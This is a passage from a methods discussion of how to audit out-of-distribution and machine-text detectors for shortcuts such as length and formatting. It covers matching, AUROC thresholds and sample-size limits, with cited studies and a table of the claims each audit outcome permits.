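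Subtraction makes more sense in some tests of whether a model trained on particular data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same procedure on the target model and on a model with entirely different training data. Both runs use the same datasets, so extra accuracy on the target model suggests that it trained on them. An OOD audit has no equivalent comparison model, because nobody can build a copy of the detector that differs only in not using meaning.

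### When is a pair too easy?

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested whether language models had trained on benchmark items, and limited how well a classifier that sees only the text could separate the items seen in training from the rest. When both groups came from one corpus, a test passed if the classifier's AUROC was at most 0.55 or if its 95% interval included 0.5. For groups from different datasets, the AUROC limit was 0.75.

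An interval can include 0.5 just because there are few texts. In one of Saghir's tests, only 14 texts per side remained after matching, and the interval for the detector's AUROC ran from 0.376 to 0.801. Shihab and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which required the upper end of the interval to be at most 0.55. One test with an AUROC of 0.544 and an interval of 0.512 to 0.579 passed the original rule but failed the stricter one. Six other tests, which compared texts from different corpora, had AUROCs of about 0.95 and failed both. Shihab and colleagues therefore based their claims about memorisation on other experiments.

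The strict rule could work for auditing length and formatting in a same-source OOD pair, but applying it to counts of individual words would be a mistake because a new subject brings new words.

Whether a pair is too easy also depends on its intended use. A pair is useful for ranking good detectors only if the best one-class baseline falls short of 1 by much more than the uncertainty in the detectors' scores. On the invented pair, the TF-IDF baseline scores 0.84, which leaves plenty of room for ranking, even though the supervised bag-of-words classifier scores 0.98.

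The researcher should choose the limits before seeing the detector's scores. The table gives a reasonable claim for each outcome.

| Outcome of the audit | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| A one-class surface baseline matches the detector | The detector catches this OOD set, but the pair gives no reason to prefer it to the baseline |
| Surface features separate the sets almost perfectly, and too few texts remain after matching | The detector separates these two datasets by an unknown cue |
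| The detector beats the baselines on matched texts | It uses something beyond the matched cues, at least on those texts |
| The detector falls to chance on matched texts | The raw score says little about texts of similar length and format |
| Surface features are near chance on the full sets, and the detector does well | The measured surface features cannot explain the score |

### Controls used in machine-text detection

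Researchers who study detectors of AI-written text often control for length, because AI answers tend to be longer than human ones. They can also control for topic more easily than OOD researchers can, because a person and a model can write about the same thing.

In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) trimmed the longer text in each pair to the token length of the shorter one. For most of their datasets, they first kept only human texts of at least 200 words and asked a model to continue each opening for about 150 words. The 200-word minimum left only 143 pairs on one dataset, compared with 500 on the others.

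Trimming can also create a new shortcut. On one set of questions and answers, the trimmed texts averaged between 170 and 183 tokens, below the models' limit of 200. Many AI answers had therefore probably ended naturally, while the matching human answers stopped mid-sentence. Checking for a final full stop might distinguish the two quite well. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) avoids this by cutting essays only at the end of a sentence, though this makes their lengths only roughly equal.

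Both papers found that every detector did worse on shorter texts, so trimming the texts in an OOD pair will probably remove some real evidence along with the shortcut.

Baidya and colleagues kept the texts whole and matched each human answer with an AI answer whose word count was within 20%. Judging by the sizes of their training and test sets, they kept about 99% of one collection and 95% of the other, far more than the 25% kept in the invented example. But a 20% tolerance can leave a consistent difference in length. If every AI answer were 15% longer than its human partner, all the pairs would qualify, and a rule that picked the longer text would be right every time. Yet if log-lengths had a standard deviation of 0.8, the AUROC for length over all texts would be only about 0.55, so the researcher should also check length within pairs.

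Another option is to report results by length. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) uses equal numbers of human and AI texts from four domains, but text length varies greatly between domains. It therefore analyses length ranges and domains separately, and detector rankings change substantially between domains.

### What matching can miss or remove

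The matched repair posts and gardening questions may still differ in ways the researcher didn't measure. For example, gardening questions might often begin with "Can anyone identify". The bag-of-words classifier's matched AUROC of 0.92 could come from such phrasing as well as from plant names. Masking the content words and rerunning the classifier on the matched texts would help show how much each contributes, but no list of audits covers every possible cue.

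Small samples are a more common problem. Near chance, the 95% interval for an AUROC is about ±0.05 with 250 texts per side, and narrowing it to ±0.03 takes about 710. Comparisons between detectors also need enough texts. On Spam, with 93 matched texts per side, Saghir found that nearest-neighbour distance beat the trajectory radius by 0.149, with an interval of 0.094 to 0.219. On Jailbreak, with 18 per side, the trajectory radius was ahead by 0.073, but the interval was −0.149 to 0.295, so either detector could be better.

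Matching can also remove differences that matter in use. If people who want a plant identified usually write one line and attach a photo, a repair forum's detector would have to catch short texts too, but the matched test would leave most of them out. Matching on words would remove even more. Meeus and colleagues describe a method that selects texts so that both sets have similar frequencies of short word sequences. That suits membership inference, where the two sets should be alike, but on the invented pair it would favour gardening questions that barely mention gardening.
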